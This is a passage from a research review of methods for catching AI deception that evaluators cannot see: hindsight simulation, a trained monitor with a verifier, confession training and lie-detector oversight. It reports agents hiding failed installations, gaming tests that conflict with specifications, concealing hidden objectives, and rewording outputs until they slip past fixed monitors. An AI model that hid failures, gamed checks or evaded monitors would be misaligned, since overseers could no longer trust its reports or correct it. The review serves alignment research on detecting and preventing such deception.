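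The final user does not need to see the extra information. In the NumPy example, evaluators could check during training whether NumPy was installed. The agent would then learn to install it quietly, so users would still get a short log.

However, complete records are often too long to read, and the harm from a bad action may appear only later. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to tell evaluators what they are missing.

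### Judging after the consequences

The method in *RLHS*, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators what happened to somebody who followed the AI's advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model predicts them. For a shopping chatbot, the procedure has five steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer buys a product from each shop or leaves without one.
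3. Another model, the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The customer, now knowing the outcomes, chooses the better service.
5. Training uses these choices in the usual way, with either PPO or DPO.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer judges the conversation by what they expect to happen.

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had one firm requirement and had to ask about it. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and served as the world model. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

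These are the results for a Llama 2 shopping chatbot, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were very satisfied with advice that left them worse off than buying nothing. Hindsight feedback removed most of the gap between satisfaction and utility, although utility was still only 0.18, far from the maximum of 1. In the restaurant and course tasks, ordinary RLHF also raised satisfaction while lowering utility, and hindsight feedback raised utility.

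The researchers then gave 200 people a shopping task with a Llama 3 chatbot. Immediately after choosing, people rated the chatbot almost equally under both training methods, at 3.74 out of 5 with ordinary RLHF and 3.69 with hindsight training. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating fell to 2.65 with ordinary RLHF but was 3.71 with hindsight training. True utility was −0.16 with ordinary RLHF and 0.43 with hindsight training. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with ordinary RLHF and 23% with hindsight training.

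#### When the simulation is wrong

The world model need not be perfect. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, smaller model to simulate outcomes, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model as simulator. Their explanation is that the world model can predict outcomes without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by making false claims.

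Random mistakes weaken the feedback without reversing it. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, and the simulation shows the wrong outcome 20% of the time. On average, the two products then look worth 0.6 and −0.6, so the suitable one still scores higher.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the world model always predicts that a certain brand has 8K resolution, the chatbot can earn approval by recommending that brand. Keeping the conversation out of the simulation stops the chatbot from creating new errors, but the chatbot can still exploit existing ones.

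#### When the consequences look the same

An accurate simulation can also leave out something important. The researchers' main version, partial hindsight, shows the customer only how the chosen product turned out. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot said only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and found the racks were adjustable. The purchase had a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81, but a customer who thought no other model had adjustable racks would value it at 1. Showing the outcomes for all three options, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, would reveal the mistake.

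The software examples show the same limit. In the NumPy example, a simulated user could run a program that needs NumPy. If the program worked, the evaluator would know that the agent had installed NumPy quietly, and standard RLHF would select the best policy whatever the evaluator had believed before. Hindsight would prevent both deceptive inflation and overjustification in this example.

In the CUDA example, a simulation that showed only whether CUDA worked would not help, because the evaluator already knows from the drivers-only log that CUDA is missing. A program that needs CUDA would fail whether the agent had stopped or had hidden a failed installation, so the evaluator's suspicion p_H would stay the same. The simulation would have to continue until the hidden failure caused further damage that the evaluator could recognise.

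The theory in the paper supports looking further ahead. With N steps of hindsight, the later consequences that remain unseen can change the difference between two returns by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 without hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps of it and 0.05 with 50. The result assumes that the evaluator judges everything within those steps correctly.

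### A monitor that reads the whole run

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* leaves the evaluator's view unchanged and adds a penalty for deception. An agent does a task and receives its observed return. A second language model, the monitor, reads the complete run and either accuses the agent of deception or reports no problem. To make an accusation, the monitor has to quote the behaviour and the evidence against it.

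A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's work. A text search first confirms that the quotations are genuine, and the verifier then judges whether they support the accusation. The monitor earns a positive score for a supported accusation and a negative one for a false accusation. The agent loses λ times any positive score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The monitor trains faster than the agent so it can adapt when the agent finds new ways to deceive.

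#### How large the penalty must be

If the verifier is perfect and some optimal policy involves no deception, Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the agent has no reason to deceive. For every deceptive policy π,

λ × (expected verifier score against π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π*)

Here Δ = J_obs − J is the evaluation error, and π* is an honest optimal policy. The penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's mistakes.

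In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, hiding errors raises the evaluation error by 1.5. Half the runs contain a hidden failure. If the verifier gives each hidden failure a score of 1, the condition is 0.5λ > 1.5, so λ must be above 3. This condition is stricter than necessary. Hiding errors raises the observed value by only 1, so any λ above 2 would make honest logging more rewarding.

Theorem 2 allows for mistakes by the verifier. Let c be the score for a correct accusation. A perfect verifier scores a correct report at least c higher than an incorrect one. If the real verifier's average score for any report is off by at most ε, the gap is still at least c − 2ε. This is positive when ε is below c/2, so the monitor does best by reporting correctly, provided the penalty is also large enough to allow for the errors.

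The researchers estimated ε at 0.18c for their main verifier, well below the limit. But they calculated this from average error rates, while the theorem needs ε to bound the error for every possible run and report. A verifier that was nearly always right but consistently missed one kind of deception would have a low average error and still not meet this condition.

#### Results on three benchmarks

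In the role-playing benchmark, an agent's private work log records earlier misconduct, such as leaving a backdoor in a customer's code. The customer then asks why their website was hacked. In SearchQA, an agent answers factual questions and has access to a forbidden tool that supplies the answers. In WebShop, an agent buys products and has access to two forbidden tools that make the task easier. In both SearchQA and WebShop, success counts only if the agent avoids the forbidden tools.

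| Training of Qwen3-8B | Deception in role-play | Success in SearchQA | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Task reward plus general safety training | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor, simple verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor, with accusations and verifier | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
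| Monitor that keeps learning | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

Agents trained against fixed monitors deceived more often in role-play than the untrained model. They tried different wordings until one got past the monitor, and training then made that wording more common. A monitor that kept learning prevented this, even when it was a 3B model supervising the 8B agent.

Averaged over three agents, the method beat the best baseline by 26.0 points in role-play, 15.3 in SearchQA and 39.8 in WebShop. Much of that lead came from the two 4B agents. The 8B agent's leads were smaller, at 10.9, 9.8 and 5.4 points. It is unclear how the method would compare on today's much larger models.

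SearchQA also measures rule-breaking more than concealment. With the task reward alone, the 8B agent used the forbidden tool in every episode but concealed it in only 5.2% of them. Stopping this rule-breaking is useful, but it is different from stopping an agent that hides its errors.

#### Does penalising deception stop overjustification?

In the NumPy example with p_D = 0.1, the quiet installation and the verbose log are both honest, so neither is penalized. The verbose log has the higher observed value, 2.5 against 0.75, so the agent still chooses it. Theorem 1 rules out deceptive policies but doesn't guarantee that the agent picks the best honest one.

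The prompts in the experiments have the same gap. They instruct the monitor to ignore ordinary answer quality and failed tasks, so the agent receives no penalty for a long, unwanted log unless the task reward already includes one.

Monitoring can still help indirectly, because it makes trust safer. Suppose the penalty is large enough to rule out hidden failures, and that the monitor also treats silently skipping NumPy as deception. With r = 1, standard RLHF would select the best policy under these conditions:

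| Task | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5 | p_H above 83% | Any p_H |
| CUDA, p = 0.1 | Never | p_H below 58% |
| NumPy, p = 0.5 | Never | p_D above 80% |

An evaluator who trusts a silent log now gets the best policy in all three tasks, but a suspicious evaluator still gets overjustification in the last two. If evaluators know that the monitor works, they have good reason to trust a silent log.

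Developers could also show the monitor's verified findings to the evaluator. A reliable report that the agent had not hidden a failure would lower p_H to 0, and the evaluator would then give stopping after the drivers its true value of 1. The experiments used the findings only to calculate penalties.

### Asking the model

The agent often has the information the evaluator needs. If the CUDA agent truthfully answered the question "Did you hide a failed installation?", the evaluator could value each log correctly. Lang and colleagues suggest getting such answers from the agent as an alternative to modelling beliefs. They connect this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when people cannot check the answer.

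Training the agent to answer honestly is difficult because evaluators can reward honesty directly only on questions they can check. On other questions, an answer that matches what evaluators would believe gets as much approval as an honest one, and more when the truth is unwelcome. The answer is then another report by the agent about itself, with the same incentive to make it false.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran a contest for solutions in early 2022. The contest received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but the problem remained open. Anthropic still listed it in 2026 among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) came to a negative conclusion, though a general impossibility would not rule out methods that work for particular kinds of question.

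Researchers have made progress on such narrower cases. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models trained to keep secrets, such as the user's gender. Several techniques helped auditors uncover the secrets, some by questioning the model and others by examining its internal workings. The researchers could check the answers because they had planted the secrets, whereas developers usually cannot check answers about a model's own knowledge.

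#### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to admit its faults. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had put in their instructions. Over several rounds of questioning, this approach revealed nearly all the objectives, while models without this fine-tuning and other methods revealed almost none. The approach still worked when the researchers told the models to keep the objective secret and gave them a false one to offer instead.

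Another approach rewards confessions separately from the task, so that admitting a fault need not lower the rating of the work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception* objects that confession training depends on models recognising their own faults. Models often seem to do so when they cheat deliberately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks by satisfying a test that conflicted with the specification. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged the conflict in 97% of the episodes and considered whether anyone would notice in 35%.

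What the agents told users varied widely between models. In many partial disclosures, the agent used a neutral term such as "compatibility value" for a special case and did not admit that the special case broke the specification. A user could read such a disclosure and still overestimate the work. Training would therefore have to reward clear admissions, and it would not catch mistakes the agent had not noticed.

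Reliable self-reports could also prevent overjustification, since a trusted one-line success message would make the long log unnecessary. Training on faults alone may not be enough, because the evaluator also needs to believe the agent when it reports success.

### A few full inspections

Developers who can afford some complete inspections could combine them with many cheap judgements. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off for tasks with two possible answers. They set the cost of a correct label at $1 and that of an unreliable label from a small model at $0.10. A larger model trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones:

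| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Roughly half of the $257 went on correct labels, although they made up only a tenth of all labels. Using correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy to 79%.

These were classification tasks, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to RLHF. Evaluators who see only part of a run all tend to make the same mistake, so collecting more of their judgements does not correct it. In the CUDA example with p_H = 0.5 and β = 1, evaluators who read the log prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% for evaluators who see everything. If a program simply pooled their answers, full inspections would have to make up more than 62% of the comparisons between these two runs for the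 visible failure to come out ahead.

Full inspections therefore need to go where less thorough judgements are likely to be wrong. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a lie detector to check the model's internal activity for signs of deception and send suspicious answers to a careful evaluator. A less thorough evaluator judges the rest, and prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The researchers simulated both evaluators.

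With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters were undetected deception after training, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The detector worked less well on unfamiliar data. When trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models.

A simpler version penalises every flagged answer without sending it to a careful evaluator. It left a similar amount of deception, about 10–20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. But it also teaches the model to avoid truthful answers that the detector flags, which could produce something like overjustification. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure how training affected the models' broader abilities. They also studied only lies detectable from the conversation, so a hidden software failure would be a harder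 test.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it must know | Main cost | Failure it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief modelling | How evaluators interpret what they see | Measuring their beliefs | Either one, if the model is wrong or ambiguity remains |
| Hindsight simulation | The facts that determine the outcome | Simulating consequences | Either one, if good and bad runs have similar visible outcomes |
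| Monitoring game | The complete run and what counts as deception | Training a monitor and running a verifier | Overjustification |
| Latent-knowledge questions | How to recognise an honest answer | Developing a reliable method | Either one, if answers are false |
| Confessions | Enough known faults to train on | Collecting examples and checking admissions | Deceptive inflation from unnoticed faults, and overjustification if evaluators doubt reports of success |
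| Mixed inspection | Which runs need a full inspection | Expert time | Either one, in runs that nobody inspects |

Of these approaches, only belief modelling needs no extra information about what happened in a particular run. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, and belief-aware learning chose the best policy in three of them. Belief modelling may therefore be useful when nobody kept a complete record. When a complete record exists, checking it is usually more direct than estimating what evaluators believe about the parts they did not see.

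The monitoring game has the most relevant evidence on deceptive inflation, because its researchers tested it on agents that could hide their actions from the evaluator. Hindsight simulation was studied with real users, but its tasks had outcomes that were easy to simulate. A developer worried about both deceptive inflation and overjustification could use a monitor to find hidden faults and give evaluators the monitor's verified findings about both good and bad work.
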